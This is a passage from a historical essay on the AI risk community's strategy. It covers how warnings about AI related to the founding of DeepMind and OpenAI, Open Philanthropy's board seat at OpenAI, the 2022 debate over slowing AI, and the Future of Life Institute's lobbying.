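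The charge that the network pushed an apocalyptic agenda fits 2023 much better than the years before it. Bordelon's clearest example is from April 2023, when Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, sent out a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. This was advocacy, and it was less open than most of the community's earlier work.

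But the earlier work had made such a change of direction easier. Dafoe had wanted experts to have the trust of powerful people before a decision arrived, and in 2023 some critics were objecting to that. Campos and Schiff describe the movement as led by an elite, unlike the mass movements on climate change or animal welfare. A small group of advisers can avoid a public backlash for years, but when people notice it, it has few outside supporters to defend it.

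Supporters and critics agreed that the network had influence in part because Congress and the federal agencies had very few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said government offices needed permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped one day nobody would need fellowships like his.

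## Did warnings about AI help to found DeepMind and OpenAI?

A common story about the AI risk community is that its warnings had already backfired once, because some of the people who heard them started the companies that later raced to build advanced AI. If that is true, warning governments might have been even worse. A lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders has made many of their emails public, so much of the story can be checked.

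### How DeepMind got its first money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. In an interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI the "no.1 risk for this century", and he thought technology would probably play a part in human extinction. At the end of 2011 he still considered 2025 the most likely year for human-level AI.

Few investors were interested in AI in 2010. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). They wanted to meet Peter Thiel, a technology investor who supported the institute. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history for the *New York Times*, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned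 to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, making him its first major investor.

Thiel doesn't seem to have invested mainly for the sake of safety. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, explains that he was comfortable with the investment partly because it went against prevailing opinion. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn was more worried about the risks, but his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He said so in a comment preserved in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting a writer who had made him sound like a founding backer.

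The three founders believed they were uniquely well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, since he wanted to reduce the harms of AI without giving up its benefits. The conditions they set when they sold the company suggest that they were sincere. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. Facebook offered them more money than Google but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million.

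The AI risk community helped DeepMind by introducing its founders to an investor. There is much less evidence that the community's warnings gave them the idea for the company. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build a thinking machine, and the Singularity Summit was as much about the promise of such machines as about their dangers.

### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

The warnings seem to have mattered more in the founding of OpenAI. Metz and colleagues trace Musk's worry to a lunch with Hassabis in about 2012. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists to Mars and destroyed them. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter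 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts on "superhuman machine intelligence" in early 2015. He recommended Bostrom's book and thought such machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In the second post he called on governments to regulate their development.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he would prefer that someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, and promised to comply with regulation and support it "aggressively". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. These messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v.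 Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection posted on LessWrong.

A month later Altman proposed a fuller plan, in which the lab would try to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded Open Philanthropy.

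In the same email Altman discussed a letter calling for regulation. He had publicly asked for regulation only a few months before, but he now thought they should wait to publish the letter until the lab was under way, and then present it as something the work had led him to think about. He expected more people to support it by then. Musk agreed to everything. The opening paragraphs that he and Altman drafted for OpenAI's launch in December promised to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely, but did not mention regulation.

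Musk gave his own reasons in court in April 2026, during his case against OpenAI, Altman and others over the company's move away from its non-profit form. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that he told the jury AI could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all". He said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not care enough about safety and had called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to AI. Musk had therefore wanted an open-source non-profit as a "counterpoint" to Google.

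Musk had given this explanation before the trial. In a February 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he called OpenAI a "counterweight to Google", and the same fear appears throughout the early emails. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote to him that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Tom's Hardware attributes those words to Musk, but The Tech Emails Files, an online index of documents from the trial, lists the email as Sutskever's.

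Musk had less noble motives too. He was angry at losing DeepMind to Google, and in late 2017, according to Metz and colleagues, he tried to take control of OpenAI and turn it into a commercial operation allied with Tesla. When the others resisted, he left. But Musk said he left to concentrate on his other companies, as *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports.

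The court did not settle whose account was right. The judge would not let the lawyers argue about human extinction in front of the jury, and in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He has said he will appeal.

OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals from the start. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI then raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Musk, who eventually gave about $38 million, also insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, because he thought anything much smaller would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

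Anthropic is a partial third case, because worry about safety led its founders to start a competitor but did not bring them into the field. They were already building advanced AI. Dario Amodei and about 15 engineers and scientists founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he thought the partnership with Microsoft had become too commercial. They planned to build AI under much tighter controls, and two years later they accepted large investments from Amazon and Google.

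### What the participants thought

Some people objected to OpenAI almost immediately. In January 2016 a correspondent, unnamed in the published emails, told Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and sent him an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Sutskever told his colleagues that the essay's concern was that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computing power to build the unsafe one. He conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but thought that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

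Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a better defence when a journalist asked about the risk. He wrote that if many people had AI of about the same power, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This might work against a human who misused AI, but it would do little about an AI that nobody could control. Having more developers would also mean more chances to build one.

Yudkowsky took OpenAI's creation very hard. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he said on a podcast that he had cried alone late at night and thought that humanity "will not rise above". Yet on 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the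 decision to start openai". He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was right about DeepMind, because Yudkowsky did make the introduction to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm. Altman's first email to Musk about the project mentions Google but not Yudkowsky, and in his blog post Altman recommended Bostrom. But Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's earlier work, so Yudkowsky could have influenced OpenAI's founding indirectly.

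Musk now accepts part of the criticism. In July 2026 he told *The Economist*'s editor that his attempt to balance Google had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He pointed to Anthropic's split from OpenAI as an effect he had never anticipated. But he had already founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that year that Musk had become frightened of AI and "once again decided to do the worst possible thing".

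### The lesson for governments

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. The information can be specific, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea. Drawing attention to a potent idea can be dangerous even when the information is already public, a risk known as an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of options, and can learn from a warning which ones experts consider most powerful.

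Al-Qaeda is an example of how warnings can draw attention to a dangerous technology. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the group's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that it had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Musk and Altman agreed with the warning and did not intend harm. They decided to build the technology themselves because they trusted themselves more than Google. This is more troubling in one respect, because warning only well-meaning people would not have prevented OpenAI's founding.

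Warnings about advanced AI led some capable people to conclude that they should build it before someone worse did, and the argument for caution is that a government might conclude the same. Such a government would have far more money than OpenAI's founders, could work in secret, and would probably distrust a foreign rival more than Musk distrusted Page. Warning governments could therefore start a more dangerous race than the one between the companies.

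This is a good reason for silence only if the warnings made a real difference to the companies and governments are likely to respond roughly as the founders did.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

DeepMind might have failed in 2010 without Thiel, given how little interest there was in AI. But by 2012 companies were competing for AI researchers. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it, and they decided to hold an auction. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft gave up after bidding $37 million, and Google won at $44 million while the bids were still rising.

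These companies were bidding because the network worked. They would have spent heavily on AI whether or not anyone had warned of extinction, so the community's help probably gave DeepMind a few years' head start rather than creating the industry. But DeepMind was unusual in wanting to build general intelligence when larger companies mostly wanted better products. Without DeepMind, that goal might have taken longer to become respectable.

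OpenAI is a stronger case. Musk testified that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, and he argued that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. That account suited him as a plaintiff, and it doesn't fit the emails very well, because it was Altman who proposed an AI project in May 2015. Altman might also have found other donors, since he already had three more billionaires in mind for the governing board. But both men had read Bostrom and were afraid of what Google would do. If neither had worried about advanced AI, it is hard to see why they would have started a non-profit to compete with Google.

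OpenAI also seems to have sped up AI development. Its language models used a design that Google researchers had published in 2017, so Google could have built something similar. But *Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with scale, and fell behind for a while. After ChatGPT came out, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Other companies would probably have made such products eventually, but OpenAI's founders very likely caused them to appear sooner.

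The warnings also did some good. If companies were going to build advanced AI anyway, having some founders who worried about it was useful. DeepMind's founders would have had little reason to ask Google for an ethics board if nobody had alarmed them. Altman's plan for OpenAI would have required its board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But these safeguards were weaker than they sounded. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in November 2023 because they no longer trusted him, but they gave way within five days under pressure from investors and employees.

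### Would governments behave like founders?

OpenAI's founders had to compete if they wanted to change who built AI first, because Altman did not think anyone could stop its development and he and Musk had no power over Google. The American government, by contrast, could have inspected DeepMind's parent company, set conditions on its research or forbidden some of it. For the government, building a rival would have been an odd response to a danger that came from American companies.

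Governments facing a foreign rival are in much the same position as Musk was. If the US government does not believe that a treaty with China would hold, it may reason, as Altman did, that someone will build the technology and it should not be the other side. The founders' example, like Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt, is therefore a reason for caution mainly about warnings that a rival might win.

The founders were also a small and unusual part of the audience. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and very few of its readers founded an AI company. Suppose a thousand people with enough money or talent to start one hear the warning, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If only five governments could build advanced AI, each would need about a 33 per cent chance of starting a programme for the chance of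 at least one programme to be as high. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the governments as independent, although one government's programme could easily provoke another's. A national programme could also do much more damage than a start-up. Still, one or two companies can appear even if nearly everyone reacts sensibly, so the founding of OpenAI is weak evidence about how a typical listener behaves.

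Governments also make decisions differently. Musk could promise in a single email to cover any shortfall in a billion-dollar commitment, whereas a president or minister usually has to persuade a treasury, a legislature and several departments, any of which may think the subject absurd. This slows down both reckless programmes and regulation, though a secret military project might avoid most of the process.

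Demonstrations may affect governments more than warnings do. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in front of 200 million viewers. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, later compared AlphaGo's effect in China to the shock that Sputnik gave the United States, and China published its national AI plan in 2017. If Lee is right, the AI risk community may have contributed to national competition by helping to fund a company whose work impressed officials, and staying silent towards governments could not have prevented this.

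### Who drew the lesson before 2023?

Before 2023, few people seem to have cited DeepMind and OpenAI as a reason not to warn governments. The FHI race model predates OpenAI by two years. Karnofsky and Flynn gave other reasons for their caution in 2016 and 2017, and even Belfield, writing in 2022, based his case on nuclear weapons and missiles.

Until ChatGPT came out, it was not obvious that founding OpenAI had mattered very much. In December 2018 Musk himself put its chance of being relevant at zero, and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". People had criticised OpenAI's openness from the start, but it became much easier to describe its creation as a disastrous result of AI warnings once the company was leading the race.

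The lesson therefore comes partly from hindsight. However, members of the community knew many of the founders personally, and some may have privately discussed the warnings' effects.

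## Why did they try to influence AI companies rather than governments?

In the late 2010s only a few organisations were trying to build transformative AI, and the leading ones were private. Many of the people who worked there already took the danger seriously, and they could change how they tested a system, or decide not to publish it, without waiting for a legislature. Influencing these companies looked easier to the AI risk community than persuading a government, and it avoided most of the dangers that Karnofsky and Flynn had described. A company's publication rule was unlikely to provoke a race between countries. The company could also drop the rule the next day, whether it was a mistake or a good rule.

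The most direct way to influence a company was to work there. DeepMind and OpenAI both employed safety researchers by 2017. Brundage, who had written the 80,000 Hours guide to AI policy careers, joined OpenAI in 2018, and Dafoe moved from GovAI to DeepMind in 2021.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership in reply.

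In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through its partnership with OpenAI than through the funding itself. It wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such an organisation could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their field more respectable. It could also help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close, so working with companies was partly a way to prepare for dealing with governments later.

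Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy's staff could not predict what would need to be done by then, but they expected to understand the situation better from inside OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

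Some people thought Open Philanthropy had paid too much for its seat on OpenAI's board. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) records a three-year grant to MIRI that October of $3.75 million, an eighth of what OpenAI received. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had hoped that OpenAI would lend respectability to safety work, but Hoffman suspected that the grant instead lent respectability to OpenAI, because a funder known for worrying about AI had vouched for it.

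Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to decide which AI organisations were most important.

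These ties later extended to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, co-founded it and became its president, and Karnofsky joined in 2025. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then one of effective altruism's largest donors. If these funders had asked governments to restrain the leading AI companies, the restrictions would have affected their friends, relatives and investments. These ties don't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

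It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. According to OpenAI's announcement, Karnofsky was one of four directors after Musk left the board in February 2018, along with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to think about them. The commenter added that it is difficult to establish what any director changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

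### Promises from companies

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter setting out its principles, as it had said it would when Musk left. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In the FHI race model, this would remove a team from the race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to deserve its help.

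In February 2019 OpenAI tried a different kind of restraint with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers complained that the company was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The episode got AI researchers arguing about whether they should publish everything, a question few of them had debated before. It also showed how little one company could do alone, since two graduate students announced in August that they had reproduced the full model.

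The Windfall Clause, a profit-sharing promise that FHI researchers proposed in 2020, would take effect only if a company's profits became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Making the promise in 2020 would cost a company almost nothing, because none was close to earning that much, but a company that was close would be much harder to persuade. OpenAI had adopted a similar idea in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, by which time the cap might have cost investors money.

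### Pessimism about governments

Karnofsky and Flynn were cautious about governments because they thought a government might act on a warning and do harm. Others were pessimists who thought governments were too incompetent to help, or that nobody could get them to listen. Caution is a reason to wait until there is a good policy to offer officials, but a pessimist would expect even that policy to fail.

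In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees, and MIRI published the transcript that November. He thought the main problem was technical. He said that even several major governments working together could not stop someone else from building a lethal AI within a couple of years of the first project unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

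One invitee asked about spreading public fear to make every AI project harder. Yudkowsky replied that this might delay AI by three months or two years, and asked what purpose the delay would serve if everyone still died. He also expected officials to use the fear to justify their own project, and he considered government "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. An invitee pointed out that public disapproval had probably held back human genetic manipulation by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public had rejected good and bad uses alike and driven the science into other countries, so it was not an example of anyone directing public fear towards a good end.

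He had more specific hopes for companies. He thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep dangerous discoveries secret, even from most of their colleagues, without losing pay or promotion, because he thought every published advance shortened the time left before artificial general intelligence. He did not expect any of this to be enough without a technical breakthrough, although he admitted that pessimism about cooperation could be self-fulfilling.

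The response to COVID-19 seemed to support the pessimists. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, argued this in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, writing as So8res (2022). In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it, was a good test because few people had much money at stake in it and a pandemic had just killed millions. If governments would not ban it even then, Soares did not expect them to cooperate on AI, where companies had fortunes to make. By October 2022 he thought the community had achieved "approximately nothing".

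Several readers disagreed. One, who had spent the pandemic in Britain, came to think that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. Another listed threats that governments had handled well, including the Y2K bug and loose Soviet nuclear weapons. A third wrote that campaigners usually allow six to ten years for a significant law, whereas Soares had allowed less than two. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* added that people in AI policy were mostly hoping for measures that governments already knew how to take.

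The most useful reply described how the Biden administration had included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in its spending plans, but the money was dropped in negotiations with Congress. The commenter thought the plan's supporters had enough friends in the administration to get it onto the agenda but not enough public support to protect it. On this view, the problem was the community's reliance on insiders, which it was repeating with AI. Soares also gave up early on his own test case, an international ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for such research, although this was far from an international ban.

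Pessimism about governments' competence is also rather hard to reconcile with caution about engaging them. If a government can't organise a sensible response to a pandemic, there is less reason to fear that it will win a race to build superintelligence. To hold both views, someone has to believe that governments are better at building dangerous technology than at restraining it. The Manhattan Project and the failed nuclear talks of 1946 fit that belief, but the Nunn-Lugar programme doesn't.

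### The dispute of 2022

By 2022 more people were asking why the community did not try to slow AI down. Scott Alexander called it the question he heard most often about AI safety. He answered it that August in an essay usually known as "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", which appears on his blog Astral Codex Ten as *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. That title is a joke about how odd it would be if Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties, as AI safety researchers and AI developers did.

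Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow down the ones that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he accepted that a thirty-year delay might be worthwhile even if a worse company got there first.

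Alexander did not reject laws, which would also bind Facebook. He considered safety standards, limits on training data and an alliance with trade unions and privacy campaigners. He would even have put up with rules that let only three large companies do the research, slowly. But American laws would not bind China, and an agreement with China sounded "really hard" to him. When people in AI policy asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded that they had a point.

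He also thought that the community had a lot to lose from a quarrel with the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a quarrel might lead them to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Karnofsky had feared the same backlash in 2016, but by 2022 the companies were doing much of the safety research, so a quarrel would have done more harm. Alexander was less impressed by the alternative. When he asked AI policy researchers what their plan was, they told him things like "I think somebody else is working on the plan".

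Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, published a long reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), on 22 December, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. She favoured slowing AI only tentatively, but she objected to people dismissing the idea before thinking about it.

Grace began with technologies that people had slowed down despite their value. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power and genetically modified food were other examples. Hardly anyone had pursued human cloning, even though countries had not explicitly agreed to avoid it. These cases refute the claim that valuable technologies are always developed as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence that people can slow down a technology that armies want, and Grace was not sure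 that the weapons on her list were useful enough to count as examples.

Grace thought people pictured coordination as a world government or a perfect treaty. In practice, countries often adopt similar rules because they have similar interests or copy each other. If AI is likely to kill everyone, a government has a selfish reason not to build it. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would slow AI development a good deal, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Her proposal also relied on influencing companies, but it made a different request of them.

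To answer the argument about losing a race, she used some simple games. In one, two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything they have, worth 10 units. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes the other's 10. The average results for one player are:

| | The other player doesn't build | The other player builds |
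|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If both are holding back, neither gains by starting, so an agreement to hold back could last. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side always gains by building.

With Grace's payoffs, a player gains by building alone whenever the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, which makes the game an ordinary arms race. She also reported that AI researchers typically put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates seem to support Alexander, though her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units, with everything else unchanged, a player gains by building alone only when the chance of disaster is below about 8 per cent. Between 8 and 90 per cent, each player should copy the other. Whether the game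 is an arms race therefore depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than a rival's victory, and the AI risk community generally thought it was enormously worse.

In another of her models, safety research by one side partly protects the other. She gave an unsafe AI only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and assumed that the rival spent nothing on safety. Half the benefit of the more careful side's research reached the rival, so that side still did best by putting everything into safety, even though it then had no chance of winning. She did not trust the exact numbers, but used them to show that the case for racing was less obvious than people assumed.

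Grace also rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray the companies. She argued that people who build something that might kill everyone have no right to expect silence from their friends. She suggested that an honest description of the worry was "we might get punished". If the community could not risk annoying the companies, she added, many people outside it could ask instead.

Her most damaging point was that the community was less ambitious about slowing AI down than about making it safe. For years, members had tried to design a superintelligence that would be safe for all of humanity. When that proved difficult they tried harder, but they treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason to give up. If Yudkowsky had taken that attitude to alignment in 2005, she wrote, there would have been no AI safety community. The inconsistency doesn't prove that political work would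 have succeeded, but it suggests that many people had never compared it with alignment work.

She agreed with another forum writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She thought this was partly because slowing AI made people think of sabotage or terrorism instead of ordinary activities such as lobbying. But she said she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might be different in Washington or even in other conversations in Berkeley. She also knew people who planned to coordinate a slowdown later. Her account is good evidence about her own circle, and it fits Alexander's description, but neither could speak for the think-tank staff Open Philanthropy was funding.

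Grace also argued that badly designed rules would still slow AI, because obstructing an industry takes less understanding than helping it. This argument addresses Karnofsky's worry about ignorant regulators only for someone who wants delay for its own sake. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* objected that red tape would also slow safety research, perhaps more than anything else.

Alexander later became much less worried about China, at least when it came to safety rules. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he called their effect on the race "too small to matter". According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, his figures were that the rules would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, while the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. He was discussing fairly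 light rules, so he had not changed his mind about stopping research altogether, but the community had mostly not asked for even light rules before 2023.

### How the strategy turned out

After ChatGPT, some members of the community blamed the strategy of influencing companies for the AI race. One reader replying to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that all the leading competitors were "AI Safety companies". Another thought that effective altruists might have to give up their close ties to the industry.

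The safety teams produced a lot of research, but they depended on their employers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. This was less generous than it sounded, because if a company's computing power grows fourfold every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply is less than a thousandth of what it has in 2027. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

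The $30 million grant had rested on the idea that a director could protect safety at a critical moment, but the legal power of OpenAI's directors was not enough when they tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023. No shareholder could overrule them. One of the four who voted to remove him was Toner of CSET, formerly of Open Philanthropy. They backed down after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Toner left the board.

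The companies' safety frameworks are better evidence for the strategy. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company listed the dangerous abilities it would test for and the precautions it would take if it found them. No law required this at the time. When California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish such frameworks, legislators could build on what the companies had already done.

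A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the FHI race model behaves the same way, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The community had funded and trusted Anthropic more than any other company, yet Anthropic gave up its promise under the competitive pressure that the strategy was supposed to ease.

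In September 2026, the companies' leaders asked for outside help. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI wanted binding national regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic could promise to admit evaluators by itself, but the other two proposals depended on its competitors and foreign governments.

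In 2017, Open Philanthropy hoped that a friendly company would help shape policy once transformative AI seemed near. AI companies' later proposals for rules are roughly what it had in mind. But by 2026 the companies were worth far more than in 2017, and officials had good reason to wonder whether the proposed rules would also protect the companies' business.

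## What did the Future of Life Institute ask governments to do?

FLI asked governments to ban autonomous weapons from 2015, and asked the European Union to regulate the most versatile AI systems from 2021, while most of the AI risk community was holding back. It usually argued from dangers that officials already recognised, such as cheap autonomous weapons, biased software and heavy costs for small firms. It rarely asked for a binding rule on the grounds that people might lose control of AI. FLI therefore disagreed with the rest of the community about lobbying, but said almost as little to legislators about the catastrophe that worried its founders.

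### A conference and a letter

In its first big project, FLI asked very little of governments. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), DeepMind's three founders helped organise the conference, and Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a session on whether AI might suddenly become far more intelligent than people. FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. On the last morning the participants discussed how to improve the law, including who should pay when a driverless car kills someone.

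Afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research priorities. Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and more than 5,000 people signed the letter. FLI's *2015 a year in review* says that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end.

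Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the conference, couldn't tell whether the letter's signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying. The letter covered many other subjects, and researchers could easily agree that AI should be beneficial. The letter still helped to raise money. When Musk gave FLI $10 million for research that month, he pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", as Robohub reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015).

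According to CSER, most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy added its own money to Musk's. FLI also invited proposals for research centres on AI policy, which would compare national and global rules, both voluntary and compulsory, and work out which would reduce risk without stifling useful technology. The rest of the community took much the same approach, with research first and requests later.

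### Autonomous weapons

FLI made its first major request to governments in July 2015, when it published a second open letter. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) described the letter as advocating a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The thousands of scientists who signed it argued that such weapons would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and end up with terrorists and dictators. They also feared that an arms race would turn the public against AI in general, and thought a ban would help prevent this. Karnofsky, by contrast, later gave the fear of a backlash as a reason not to bring regulation closer.

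In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Musk and Suleyman, signed another letter on FLI's website. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised it. The signatories urged the countries that discuss inhumane weapons at the United Nations in Geneva to find a way to protect people from autonomous weapons. When those countries met that November, FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill senators and students. Russell says at the end of the film that its component technologies already exist.

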